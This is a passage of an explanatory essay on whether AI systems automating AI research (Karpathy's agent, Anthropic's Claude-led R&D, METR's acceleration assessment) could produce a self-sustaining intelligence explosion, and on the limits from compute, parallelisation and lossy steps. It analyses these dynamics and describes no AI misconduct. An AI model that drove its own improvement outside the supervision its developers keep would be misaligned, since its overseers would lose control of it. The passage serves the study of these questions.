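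The system also did better than a version in which the agent making the changes stayed fixed, so part of its gain came from the loop. But the language model didn't improve. Once the scaffold gets as much as it can out of that model, the loop has to stop until someone supplies a better model.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, the helpful changes cut the time needed to reach the performance of GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Each of them contributed about half a per cent on average, but Karpathy found that the gains accumulated.

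Anthropic has reported that in April 2026 its best model made a small training program run about 52 times faster. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Both figures are self-reported, but they can both be right, because code for training a leading model probably has less room for improvement than a small test program, and researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

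### Has AI made Anthropic's progress faster?

Most figures on AI-led research come from the companies that do it. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. By the company's count, Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

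Answers to staff surveys are even harder to interpret. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers in May, it distinguished speed from value. People may use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, so they may finish much more work without producing much more value. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey when assessing the risk from automated research.

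The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the capabilities index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, but METR also counted unreleased models.

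METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If so, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its earlier speed without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. The guess is very uncertain. Another possible cause is the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models.

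The main estimate also depends on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including every developer's models gave 1.4, and that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

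Outsiders can't check the assessment properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

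Progress can double in speed without the acceleration being self-sustaining. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and then stops becoming more helpful, progress speeds up at first but slows towards its old rate as the remaining discoveries get harder. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without more staff or computing power, but METR studied Anthropic while it was still expanding.

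Staff reports to METR suggest that the loop may already be stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated, though METR considered them very weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. Taken at face value, this doubling would pass the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher on the index (1.15⁵ is about 2). But the figures came from informal polls, and making employees 12 times as productive doesn't necessarily make the company 12 times faster.

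### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computing power?

AI research needs ideas, which can come from people or AIs, and computing power to test them. If better thinking can make up for fewer tests, a laboratory could make much faster progress with the chips it already has. If it can't, even a million highly capable AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

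Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which is right by studying what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. A laboratory that can easily use computing in place of staff should therefore have bought much more computing per researcher. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which Jones and Tonetti also used. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress.

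Their two models produced opposite results. The first counts all research computing equally and puts the elasticity at 2.58, so more thinking could replace much of the computing. The second counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its leading AI models. Chips became cheaper, but those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. The second estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

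Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The results wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they could be badly wrong if the true ratio rose or fell over time.

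Better researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If a researcher can predict the result of a full-sized experiment from one that uses a thousandth of the computing power, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. An AI that kept improving at this could keep getting more out of the same chips. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only in large models, so small tests might miss it.

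Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what could follow. Suppose capability is training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them, in which case they might find different methods if they ran short of chips.

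### How many researchers can usefully work at once?

A thousand copies of an AI could redesign a thousand modules in a month only if they didn't interfere with or repeat one another's work. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most models of an intelligence explosion ignore this limit. Two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm, unlike two factories, which can make twice as many chairs as one.

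Some research also has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and then use what they learned to find more. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work together depends on how good the tools are.

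In his model, the outcome after AI takes over research depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, it doesn't slow an explosion. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

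AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and records without years of training. But copies of the same model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

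AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the first limit will be how many agents people can use well. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but that few people can get more value from 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. An AI could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem.

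### Easy gains and lossy steps

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI research agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the high branches. Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements, and the agent can find only 40 of them. Each week, the agent finds half of what remains of those 40, while a person working alone would find a tenth of all the remaining improvements.

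| Weeks of work | Found by the agent alone | Found by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 34 |
| 5 | 38.75 | 41 |

The agent is twice as productive in the first week, but the person overtakes it in the fifth. A second copy wouldn't help much, because both copies can reach the same 40 improvements. A newer agent that could reach 60 would bring another burst of progress, followed by another slowdown. The loop would sustain itself only if each burst improved the next agent by more than the previous burst did.

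A public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible fits this picture. Over 77 records, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new optimiser called Muon, reduced the time by 21 per cent. Two of the improvements that AI helped to find reduced it by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. However, Cunningham and Shetty wrote in April 2026, and agents may be able to do much more now.

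Some of the components that AI can improve don't have much left to gain. A kernel that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. And as one component improves, the others increasingly limit overall progress. The feedback loop can therefore be strong enough to accelerate progress for a while and then fade, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

Lambert accepts that AI is already improving itself, but he expects losses at every step. An agent may lower a model's error on a test without making the model more useful. Developers may then struggle to combine that change with others without making the model worse at other tasks, and managers have to decide which projects get scarce chips. If a loop has four steps and each passes on 80 per cent of the possible gain, only 41 per cent (0.8⁴) remains. That would reduce a theoretical *r* of 1.5 to about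 0.6 in practice.

He also points out that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers had high hopes for automated methods of designing neural networks, but that these methods never changed his job. He acknowledges that language models can do far more of a researcher's work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much of that work they will eventually do. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

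### Skills that a laboratory can't practise

An AI can practise writing fast code millions of times a day, because a computer can measure the result within seconds. It can't practise running a school or negotiating a peace treaty this way, because the results may take years to appear and nobody can repeat the attempt under the same conditions.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI could in principle become extraordinarily good at designing AI while improving slowly at most other work. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it would probably include mathematics and software more generally, since a computer can check much of that work too.

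Faster progress in a few skills could still spread to many others. An AI that was good only at research might invent a method of learning from very few examples, and a later AI could use that method to learn a job from a few weeks of experience. But reinforcement learning on mathematics has shown that developers can't count on every skill improving along with the ones they train.

### Parts of the process and parts of the mind

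Training code, data, chips and experiments are parts of the process that produces an AI, not parts of its mind. A baker can buy a better oven without changing the recipe, but can't improve the egg in a cake that is already baked. Like the better oven, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel was something Google could use without changing what Gemini knew or how it reasoned.

The parts of AI development are easy to tell apart, and developers can clearly improve some of them separately. But a bad enough fault in the training code can ruin a model however good its data is. Gains from separate improvements sometimes add up, as Karpathy's did, and sometimes overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found. We can't infer from this whether the resulting model has separate modules, because independent steps can produce a model whose abilities are completely entangled.

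The Darwin Gödel Machine is a mixed case, because its scaffold is part of the working system and the system also redesigns it. It is good evidence that an agent can improve its scaffold while the model stays the same, but it doesn't show that anyone could improve one ability inside the model separately from the others.

The structure of an AI's mind could still affect how strong the loop is. Research requires several abilities, such as writing code and judging which experiments are worth running. If these are separate, an AI could become an excellent programmer and still depend on people to choose its projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which its models' research decisions beat people's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Judgement and programming have improved over the same period, but Anthropic was improving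 its models in many ways at once. A better test would train a model only to write faster code, then check whether it also gets better at choosing experiments.
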